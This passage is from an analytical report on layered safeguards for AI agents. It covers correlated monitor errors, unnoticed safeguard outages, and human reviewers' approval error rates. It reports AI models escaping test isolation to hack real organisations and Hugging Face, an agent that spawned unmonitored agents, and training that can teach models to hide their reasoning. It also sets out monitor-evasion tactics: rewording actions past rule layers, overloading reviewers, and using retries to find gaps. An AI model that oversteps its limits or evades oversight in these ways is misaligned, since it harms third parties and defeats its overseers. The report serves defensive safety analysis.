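Some of the test items are ambiguous, so the judges may sometimes have shared a reasonable minority view. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the panel was worth only 1.99 votes on a second task with clearer right answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used a panel of 32 judges on similar questions and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Measured by how well it reproduced the spread of human opinion, that panel was worth 2.3 to 3.75 people.

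### Whether errors converge as models improve

Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes seem to be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
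|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only two points higher when they came from the same company. On the larger leaderboard, the increases were about five points for accuracy and seven for coming from the same company. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the more accurate models again made more similar errors.

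A possible objection is that the best models resemble each other because a few companies make most of them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, largely ruled this out by comparing each model only with models from other developers. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured similarity within each group. Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces, since two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on at least 80 percent of questions:

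similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Similarity rose with accuracy on both of the benchmarks they used, and harder questions explained little of the increase.

More recent models fit the pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Five smaller models with publicly available weights were right 66 percent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

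To see what this would mean for a pair of safeguards, suppose both members of a pair have the same error rate p, and their errors have correlation ρ. Then:

joint error rate = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| | Smaller models | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each | 34% | 8% |
| Joint error rate if independent | 11.6% | 0.6% |
| Joint error rate with the measured correlation | 16% | 4.8% |
| Effective number of layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |

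The leading pair is still much better, since its two models are wrong together less than a third as often as the smaller two. But a second leading model would correct only about 40 percent of the first one's errors, compared with about 53 percent for the smaller pair. Assuming that the models' errors are independent would make a developer underestimate the joint error rate by a factor of about 1.4 with the smaller models and about 7 with the leading ones.

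This evidence is a limited guide to monitors. All three studies compare models of different ability, and none follows monitors over time. Kim and colleagues' percentages also can't be converted into joint miss rates, because an exam question has several wrong answers, while a monitor that can only approve or block has just one way to be wrong about a dangerous action. Nor does accuracy fully explain why models share errors. On a second set of questions, about safety, Hossain and colleagues' three leading models were right only 71 percent of the time, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Developers should probably expect better monitors to share more of their remaining misses, but they would have to test their own pair to know how many.

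### Whether mixing vendors helps

The obvious remedy is to buy the second monitor from a different company. It helps less than one might expect.

In Yang's strict results, pairs of Claude monitors were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude model were worth slightly more, at 1.34 to 1.44, but the GPT-5.5 answers came from an older, poorly documented run. Yang also added a monitor from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with full records. Its pairs with the other four monitors were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers. Yang concludes that mixing vendors gave no advantage among the well-documented pairs.

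Hossain and colleagues likewise found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors were all models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar, at 0.60. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

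A likely reason is that companies train their models on much of the same public text. Ghanem points out that models from different vendors are trained with different procedures but usually not on different data, so they may still have learned similar patterns of what normal code looks like.

Some evidence favors adding a second vendor. In a comparison of AI reviewers, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that separate sessions with one model shared 52 to 62 percent of the problems they found, while models from different companies shared 37 to 46 percent. Some of that gap could be because the models found different numbers of problems. Even so, a second vendor may well help a little, and would also protect the developer if one company had an outage or changed its model without notice.

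Mixing models of different ability made a bigger difference. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the smaller models' errors. Adding the five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies on their own. Weak monitors may be more useful in a stack where any monitor can block an action, because they can't outvote strong ones there, but they would also raise more false alarms.

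Even a different type of model may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built for judging and found that their errors were correlated too. Yang's rule layer differs more fundamentally because it matches text instead of using a trained model.

### Results without an adversary

The test actions in Yang's study were fixed in advance and nobody was trying to get past the safeguards, so the results don't describe the worst case. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. If such an attacker gets past the rule layer every time, and Opus catches the reworded actions as often as the originals, the joint miss rate of the rule layer and Opus rises from 1.3 percent to Opus's own 10.5 percent. An attacker who found either of the two actions that all five layers missed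 could use it repeatedly.

An adversary may also exploit what the monitors read. Zanolini (2026) found in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* that the monitors misled into approving harmful actions were reliably those that relied on the same tampered source. In the coding-agent example, both monitors read the same record of the agent's actions. If the company moved one monitor to another company's model, both would still rely on that record, so it would also have to give one of them its own evidence, such as a log that the agent can't edit.

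## Safeguards that were out of service without anyone noticing

Yang's AI monitors were running, though an older model version sometimes answered in place of the intended one. A monitor that is switched off misses everything. A failure count is valid only if every safeguard is working when trouble starts. If a stack is designed to survive two failures and one safeguard has been off for months, it can be counted on to survive only one more.

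A safeguard that stops working without anyone noticing is a latent failure, and aviation regulators have already written rules for failures of this kind. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed safeguards that had been failing for weeks or months before anyone understood the problem.

### What an unnoticed outage does to the miss rate

Suppose a safeguard misses a share p of harmful cases when it is working, and is down without anyone knowing for a fraction u of the time. While it is down it misses every case, so if harmful cases arrive evenly over time:

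effective miss rate = u + (1 − u)p

The value of u depends on how often the safeguard breaks and how soon someone finds out. Suppose outages start at random at an average rate λ, someone tests the safeguard at regular intervals of length T, and every test finds any outage and leads to an immediate repair. The chance that an outage starts in a given interval is about λT, as long as that number is small. On average it starts halfway through and lasts for T/2. The share of time that the safeguard is down is therefore:

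u ≈ λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2

For example, a company has a filter that misses 1 percent of harmful requests. About once every two years, a settings change turns the filter off without anyone noticing, so λ is 0.5 per year.

| Time between tests | Share of time down | Effective miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 12.5% | 13.4% |
| One month | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| One week | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| One day | 0.07% | 1.1% |

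If the filter is tested every six months, its effective miss rate is about 13 times the 1 percent in its test results. The effective rate would be 12.5 percent even if the filter never missed anything while running.

Outages also weaken Anthropic's argument that monitoring would catch at least one of a misbehaving model's many attempts. If the attempts all come within a day or two, an outage during that time would probably cover all of them. The monitor that had a 96 percent chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts would then have only about an 84 percent chance if it were down 12.5 percent of the time.

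### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

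The cause was a single setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged. On this traffic, it disabled the real-time filters and kept their warnings from any later review, weakening two of the four layers in Anthropic's older plan. Access controls were also weak, because outside vendors vetted the contractors and many had no screening that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for.

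The formula λT/2 doesn't describe this case well, because it assumes the safeguard was working at first. The filters had never covered the contractors, so u was 1 for their traffic from the beginning. Averaged over all of Anthropic's traffic, u may have been small, but an attacker who knew about the gap could have looked for a job with a vendor, and Anthropic concedes that they could probably have got one.

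Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written to the models on these platforms during the gap. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

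This is fairly reassuring, but the check was weakest where an attacker could most easily have hidden. Staff read only 30 of about 378 flagged red-teaming conversations, even though Anthropic acknowledged that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker access.

The gap also affected a published safety argument. Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, and has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

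### Anthropic's hacking tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how good it is at hacking by giving it a fictional target and having it look for a hidden piece of information. The company turns off the filters and monitoring it uses on released models so that it can measure the model's full ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of these tests, built by an outside partner called Irregular, were mistakenly connected to the internet, and that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

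Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. thezvi treats this figure as the number of times a model had open access, which overstates what Anthropic reported. The three incidents involved six runs, but dividing six by 141,006 doesn't give a failure rate for the isolation, since most of the reviewed runs may have been properly sealed. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the company had not fully explained which models, tests and dates the figure covered.

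The first search also missed some runs that had internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that staff found them in August while collecting records for METR, along with a fourth incident from January 2026. That brought the total to seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The models still had their safety training, so their own judgement was the last safeguard. But each model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access. The misunderstanding that left the connection open therefore gave the models a reason to treat real targets as part of the exercise. One model stopped when it realised its target was real. When Anthropic reran parts of that episode, the model usually continued the attack, so its stopping may have been luck.

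In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It now thinks the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The task was unusual and instructed the model to attack something, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they suggest that a developer shouldn't treat a model's judgement as a strong second barrier in a hacking test.

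Anthropic also checked whether other safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. The filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Adding that monitor would have raised the failure count without stopping an attack based on the same mistaken belief.

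Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. These tests could therefore tolerate effectively zero safeguard failures.

### OpenAI's tests and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident lasted less time but did more damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in the company's hacking tests escaped their isolated environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The tests ran without several protections that OpenAI uses in its products. Monitors that read models' written reasoning covered most of OpenAI's internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI relied heavily on the isolation, which it had tested, but the models got past it by finding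 previously unknown flaws in a software service they could reach from inside.

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem long before the attack. The technical report from OpenAI gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Models in training had reached the internet by this date. Around the same time, an internal team saw a model with forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
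| 5 July | A second alert followed a crash of the service. Staff repaired it, and testing resumed two days later |
| 8 July | Models reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Models broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to connect its models with the attack, which Hugging Face had already made public |

The main delay was between the first warning and an adequate response, and the formula λT/2 leaves that out because it assumes an immediate repair. If the average time from discovery to repair is R:

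u ≈ λ(T/2 + R)

In the filter example, weekly tests keep the filter's downtime to about 0.5 percent. If the company takes six weeks to act on a failed test, downtime rises to about 6 percent and the effective miss rate rises from 1.5 to 7.2 percent. More frequent tests would barely help, because most of that downtime comes after the test has failed. OpenAI has since introduced automatic alerts to researchers and security staff. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

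OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors in its review.

The three cases differ in what the developer had intended and what went wrong:

| | Anthropic's contractor platforms | Anthropic's hacking tests | OpenAI's hacking tests |
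|---|---|---|---|
| Intended safeguards | Filters, a record of flagged exchanges, vendors' screening of contractors | Isolation from the internet, the model's safety training | Isolation from the internet, security alerts |
| Left out on purpose | None known for this traffic | Filters and monitoring used on released models | Filters and other protections used in products |
| What failed | Filters and record, through one setting; many vendors' screening was also inadequate | Isolation, through a misconfiguration; in most runs, the model's judgement | Isolation, through unknown software flaws; the response to early warnings |
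| Time unnoticed | About 11 months | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents; about seven for the fourth | Nearly eight weeks from first known internet access to the July 19 alert, though some staff saw signs earlier |
| What revealed it | Not given in press accounts | OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted a review; for the fourth, collecting records for METR | An alert about unusual use of credentials |

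### How common such outages are

Anthropic's August risk report describes several similar lapses. An employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents that were also unmonitored. A cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company noticed only because one of the agents deleted many jobs. thezvi reports that filters meant to keep certain harmful transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several model generations.

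Anthropic found that its training process had accidentally rewarded or penalised models partly for their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The error affected an estimated 5.1 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had believed that it had fixed almost all the causes, then found more. A monitor that reads this reasoning might miss more than it used to, and checking that it was switched on would not reveal the change.

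These disclosures show that safeguards at two leading developers can be out of service for months. They can't be used to estimate λ or u, because nobody has published how many safeguards the companies were running or how many hours those safeguards worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. That list is longer, but it also lacks the totals needed to estimate λ or u.

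The published cases also leave out every outage that nobody has found. A company that searches harder will report more outages, so Anthropic's longer list of lapses isn't evidence that its safeguards are worse than a competitor's. Outsiders have had little chance to check. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) bases its account of the OpenAI incident on a total of six days at the company. Anthropic has since signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks and wide access to staff and transcripts.

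Anthropic wrote that finding the filter gap made it think other similar problems were more likely. That seems right. A developer that has just found an eleven-month gap should put more weight on the possibility of another than on the good results of its latest monitor test.

### Assuming that one safeguard is already down

One response is to include latent failures in the design basis, as nuclear analysts do with equipment that is out for maintenance. An AI developer would assume that the most important safeguard is off, then require the remaining safeguards to be sufficient even if another one fails.

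Whether that is too cautious depends on how often the developer tests. Suppose a stack has five safeguards, each with the same outage rate as the filter in the example, and their outages are unrelated.

| Time between tests | Chance that at least one is down | Chance that two or more are down |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 49% | 12% |
| One month | 10% | 0.4% |
| One week | 2.4% | 0.02% |

If the stack is tested every six months, a safeguard is down about half the time, so a safety case built to survive one outage covers only normal operation. Weekly tests would still leave a safeguard down for about nine days a year. A company whose agents run all day would probably want to plan for those nine days, since a model could do serious damage in a single day.

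Deliberate outages are different because the developer knows about them. In their hacking tests, Anthropic and OpenAI turned off some safeguards on purpose and then lost another by accident. A safety case for the released product, with all its filters running, would not have covered those tests. Each setting in which a company runs a model with fewer safeguards needs its own count, starting from the safeguards that are switched on.

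### Better testing or another layer

One objection to requiring an extra layer is that better testing costs less, and the filter example supports this. If the company adds a second, identical filter and keeps testing every six months, the two filters together will miss about 1.8 percent of harmful requests, assuming that their outages and misses are unrelated. Testing the one filter every week lowers the miss rate to 1.5 percent, and the company doesn't have to buy a second.

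The second filter's advantage can easily be smaller. If staff test both filters on the same day, both are most likely to be down just before the next test, and the joint miss rate rises to about 2.3 percent. If a single setting turns off both filters, as happened with Anthropic's filters and their record, the rate is about 12.5 percent and the second filter adds almost nothing.

A simple daily test could catch this kind of outage. A program would send a known harmful request through each route into the model and check that the filter blocks and records it. A request sent through a contractor's account would probably have exposed Anthropic's gap on the first day, but one sent through an engineer's account might not have, because the filters were supposed to be off for some internal use. Anthropic now wants staff and outside testers to check before each evaluation that a hacking test is isolated.

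But a company can test only the routes it thinks of, and Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms in its February report. Tests can also take safeguards out of service, and one is probably why the valves at Three Mile Island were closed.

A test can also pass when the safeguard has an unknown flaw. OpenAI had tested its isolation, and the models still found a way through. The company concludes in its technical report that checking a security guarantee once isn't enough, because several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap. It plans to have its own models attack its defences continuously. It is also adding a second, independent layer of network isolation, so it evidently doesn't expect testing to be enough.

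Testing reduces u but leaves p unchanged. With daily tests, the filter's effective miss rate is about 1.1 percent, and even constant testing would not bring it below 1 percent. At that point, adding another layer helps much more than testing more often. A second filter with daily tests would cut the joint miss rate to about 0.01 percent if its outages and misses were unrelated to those of the first. A developer would therefore do well to test the first filter often enough that outages cause only a small share of its misses, and only then add another safeguard, preferably one that no single setting can turn off along with the first.

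## One deployment worked through under each position

Suppose the company with the coding agent tests its safeguards often enough to be confident they are all running. It still has to work out how many can fail together before serious harm becomes possible. Its five safeguards are the agent's trained behaviour (A), the rule layer (B), two AI monitors (C and D) and the human reviewer (E). Any action that B, C or D flags waits for the reviewer's decision, and all other actions run immediately.

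### Five safeguards and two cut sets

Harm requires A to fail, because the agent has to attempt something damaging. The attempt then succeeds if the reviewer wrongly approves it, or if B, C and D all miss it and the reviewer never sees it:

harm = A·(E + B·C·D) = A·E + A·B·C·D

The minimal cut sets are {A, E} and {A, B, C, D}. The smaller one has two members, so the failure count is one. The five safeguards would survive any four failures only if each checked every action and could stop it alone.

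Removing the reviewer would raise the count. If the company blocked every flagged action without review, harm would require A, B, C and D all to fail, so the deployment would survive any three failures. The reviewer makes the agent more useful by releasing harmless work after a false alarm, but could also mistakenly release a dangerous action that a monitor has caught.

A count of one also leaves out how many pairs of failures lead to harm. Here only {A, E} does, out of ten possible pairs. All ten could lead to harm in another stack of five safeguards with the same count, and that stack would probably be much less safe.

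### When the base model is the shared cause

A, C and D share a base model. Suppose a flaw in it (X) leads the agent to attempt a damaging action and both monitors to judge the action harmless. That leaves the rule layer and the reviewer:

harm = X·(E + B)

If one of B's rules matches the action, harm requires a second cause, either a fault in the rule layer or a mistake by the reviewer, so the failure count by cause is one. If no rule matches, nothing flags the action, so the reviewer never sees it. The flaw alone is then enough to cause harm, and the count is zero.

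The answer therefore differs between the two harms the company is worried about. A rule can match an attempt to send access keys to an outside server, but no text pattern will reliably match a hidden flaw in the company's product. Nuclear operators in Britain keep track of such differences in what ONR calls a fault schedule, a table that links each initiating fault to its frequency, its possible consequences and the measures that protect against it. Part of the company's version might look like this:

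| Harm | Does a rule match it? | Failure count by safeguard | Failure count by cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying access keys to an outside server | Yes, for the methods the rules cover | 1 | 1 |
| Planting a hidden flaw in the product | No | 1 | 0 |

The company would have to test whether the "yes" in the first row is correct. In Yang's study, the rule layer missed about half of the dangerous actions in areas its rules weren't written for.

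### A target of one harm in 1,000 years

Suppose, again for illustration, that the agent makes 100 dangerous attempts a year and the company will tolerate one serious harm in 1,000 years. The safeguards can then let through no more than one attempt in 100,000:

0.001 ÷ 100 = 0.00001

These are attempts that the agent has already made, so A can't help. Let m be the share of attempts that B, C and D all miss, and e the share of flagged attempts that the reviewer wrongly approves:

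share that succeed = m + (1 − m)e

If the reviewer wrongly approves 5 percent of attempts, the deployment misses its target by a factor of 5,000, even if B, C and D never miss anything. If B, C and D also all miss the same 1 percent of attempts, about 6 percent succeed and the company can expect six serious harms a year.

| Change to the deployment | Expected harms per year (illustrative) | Meets the target? |
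|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | No |
| A second reviewer must also approve, and their mistakes are unrelated | 1.2 | No |
| Every flagged action stays blocked | 1 | No |
| A firewall stops all but one in 10,000 of the attempts that get past the rest | 0.0006 | Yes |
| The agent makes one dangerous attempt every 60 years instead of 100 a year | 0.001 | Yes |

Without the reviewer, the automated layers would have to become 1,000 times better to meet the target. Ordinary improvements are much smaller. Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British safety company, to strengthen the AI classifier that checks its coding agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

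The firewall is the most practical of these changes, but it protects only the access keys. To deal with hidden flaws, the company would have to make attempts much rarer, or limit the damage by finding the flaws before the product reaches customers.

### How often people approve dangerous actions

The illustrative 5 percent may be far too low. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The AI classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

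Anthropic's figures are detailed enough to reconstruct how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the classifier or the testers could stop a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the classifier alone. Both missed 10.4 percent of the commands, only slightly more than the 9.5 percent expected if their misses were independent. The testers added little because they missed so many commands.

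The coding-agent company's arrangement is worse because the reviewer can release whatever the automated layers flag. With these testers and this classifier, it would stop only the 137 commands that both the testers and the classifier caught, or 13 percent.

That calculation is pessimistic, because the testers saw the dangerous command without a warning. A reviewer who sees only flagged actions, each with a reason, would probably be more careful. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. People seem to review some decisions more carefully than others. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of its requests to take single actions, although they may reject a plan because they want something else. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production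 systems themselves.

Hidden flaws are hard to catch even for people examining the code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without causing any visible test to fail. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

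In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required tests, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check itself. In five cases, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect, so a company could reasonably be suspicious of very quick approvals.

Seeing a visible failure may make reviewers more alert for a while. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people. Participants also fixed 51 percent of silent defects in the second half of the study, up from 28 percent in the first. They had seen the results of their earlier work between the two halves, so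 feedback or practice might improve the company's reviewer too.

Neither study followed professional reviewers in their normal jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work on overseeing AI consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks. The company would therefore have to measure its own reviewer's error rate.

### False alarms and the reviewer's time

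Adding more layers that can flag an action reduces misses but gives the reviewer more to read. If each of n layers wrongly flags a share f of harmless actions, and their false alarms are independent, then:

share of harmless actions flagged = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose the agent takes 5,000 harmless actions a day, each layer wrongly flags 1 percent of them, and the reviewer spends two minutes on each flag.

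| Flagging layers | Harmless actions flagged | False alarms per day | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 50 | 1.7 hours |
| 2 | 2.0% | 100 | 3.3 hours |
| 3 | 3.0% | 149 | 5.0 hours |
| 5 | 4.9% | 245 | 8.2 hours |
| 8 | 7.7% | 386 | 12.9 hours |

The company's three flagging layers would produce about 54,000 false alarms a year and at most 100 flags for real attempts, so at most about one flag in 540 would be real. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right more than 99.8 percent of the time, which helps explain how that habit develops.

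The total would be lower if the layers raised their false alarms on the same actions, but safeguards that work in different ways tend to raise them on different ones. On 246 harmless actions, Yang's rule layer raised 17 false alarms and shared at most one with each of the four main AI monitors. (It shared six with a fifth monitor, from DeepSeek.) So the difference in method that makes a rule layer useful alongside a monitor also means that nearly all of the rule layer's false alarms are extra work.

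A monitor can also get a low miss rate by flagging more actions overall, including harmless ones. In the run where Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed far fewer of Yang's dangerous actions than Sonnet 5 did, it wrongly flagged 76 of the 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged four. The company should therefore compare monitors on both missed dangerous actions and false alarms.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens when a guard sends a reviewer too many actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With 125 actions and a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72 percent of the actions to the reviewer and let through 22 percent of the dangerous ones. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 39 percent of the dangerous ones.

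This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it isn't evidence about how quickly real people tire. Anthropic's testers did get worse in longer sessions, which supports the assumption that performance declines over time. But they refused only 17 percent of dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue was the smaller part of their problem.

Overload also matters for the failure count because an agent could cause it deliberately. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88 percent of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, hiding the attack among 50 harmless actions gave it a 40 percent chance of success. When the guard sent 26 percent, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer made any mistakes. A coding agent that overloaded the reviewer this way would cause both members of {A, E} to fail,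 so the count by cause would be zero even for actions that the rules cover.

The company could require the agent to stop after a set number of flags, as Anthropic does with its coding agent. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This greatly reduces the human workload, but an agent that means harm can use the retries to look for a gap. If each try had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, 20 tries would give it an 18 percent chance of getting through at least once.

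The company could instead try to make its flags more accurate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier whose second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags and can release it. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, but raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped. Like the coding-agent company's reviewer, it mainly saves work.

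### What each position would require

All four positions would object to a safety case that claimed only "five safeguards", but they would require different changes.

| Position | To prevent the copying of access keys | To prevent hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, counting A as a safeguard | Nothing more | Nothing more |
| Fixed rule, following British nuclear practice | Two separate firewalls, with the current flags and review as a backup | Two different means of protection, at least one of which tolerates a single failure |
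| Risk target | A firewall that fails on no more than about one in 10,000 of the remaining attempts | Far fewer attempts, or limits on what a flaw could damage |
| Whole argument | Evidence that the rules, the reviewer and any firewall work as claimed | A convincing account of how the company would find a flaw in time |
| Shared cause, with a count of at least one | Tested rules, and a limit on flags so that the agent can't overload the reviewer | A person who checks every product change, flagged or not |

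The fixed rule appears twice because its result depends on whether the agent's good behaviour counts as a safeguard. If it counts, the company can leave the deployment as it is. Under British nuclear practice it doesn't count, so the deployment fails the test if the reviewer makes a mistake. Attempts that happen 100 times a year also trigger the requirement for two different means of protection.

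The company could meet this requirement for the access keys by making two firewalls its main protection, each able to block a connection on its own. If both firewalls failed together, the rules, monitors and reviewer would remain as a backup. ONR doesn't usually expect the analyst to assume a further random failure in a backup of this kind. The company would also have to install a third firewall or stop the agent whenever one was out for maintenance.

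Supporters of a risk target would probably be satisfied with one firewall. At the company's illustrative rates, it would reduce serious harm to about once in 1,700 years. But this assumes that the firewall's failures are unrelated to the other safeguards' misses, and that the company's estimate of 100 attempts a year is right. If there were 1,000, the deployment would miss its target again.

A reviewer who holds the whole-argument position wouldn't insist on a firewall. They could accept an argument from the company that its keys expire within minutes and open nothing important. For hidden flaws, they might accept a delay before release while a separate team tests the product. A good reviewer would also ask how the company knows its human approver is wrong only 5 percent of the time.

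Those who count shared causes would accept the existing protection for the access keys, provided the rules work and the agent can't flood the reviewer. A firewall would raise the count by cause from one to two, because harm would then require the base-model flaw, a firewall failure and a failure of either the rules or the reviewer. For hidden flaws, they would want a person to check every change to the product. Harm would then require both the base-model flaw and a human mistake, so the count would be one.

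That last change shows that a count of one can provide little protection. If the company's reviewers did no better than the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, they would miss about 60 of 100 hidden flaws a year. The deployment would survive any single cause of failure but exceed its risk target by a factor of about 60,000.

The positions agree more about what to do first. Each gives the company a reason to protect the access keys with a barrier that doesn't depend on the base model or the reviewer, though only some would require one. All except the literal fixed rule also treat hidden flaws as a separate and harder problem. The positions disagree about whether the agent may work on the product in the meantime. A supporter of the risk target would probably keep it away from important code, while a supporter of the whole-argument position might allow it with enough testing before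 release.

### Checking the count by disabling safeguards

An outside tester can check the company's claim by disabling safeguards and measuring how many dangerous attempts succeed. If the company claims to survive one safeguard failure, the tester needs five configurations, each with a different safeguard disabled. A claim of two failures also requires testing the ten possible pairs.

The most informative configurations are those where A has failed, with a model attempting harmful actions on purpose, because otherwise the agent may attempt almost none. Suppose 10 percent of attempts get past B, 5 percent get past both C and D, 1.5 percent get past both B and C, the same share get past both B and D, and 1 percent get past all three. The reviewer again approves 5 percent of what they flag.

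| Disabled safeguards | Attempts that succeed (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| A | 6.0% |
| A and B | 9.8% |
| A and C | 6.4% |
| A and D | 6.4% |
| A and E | 100% |
| A, C and D | 14.5% |

The 100 percent in the fifth row confirms that the deployment can't survive every possible pair of failures. The tester should also include the last row, though it isn't one of the ten pairs, because its three safeguards share a base model. The figure in that row would also be 100 percent for a hidden flaw that no rule matches. Testing only single failures and pairs would miss this, so the tester needs an extra configuration for each shared cause the company has identified.

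The result also depends on what "disabled" means. If the reviewer approves everything, every attempt succeeds once A has failed. If the reviewer is absent and flagged actions keep waiting for approval, only the 1 percent of attempts that go unflagged succeed.

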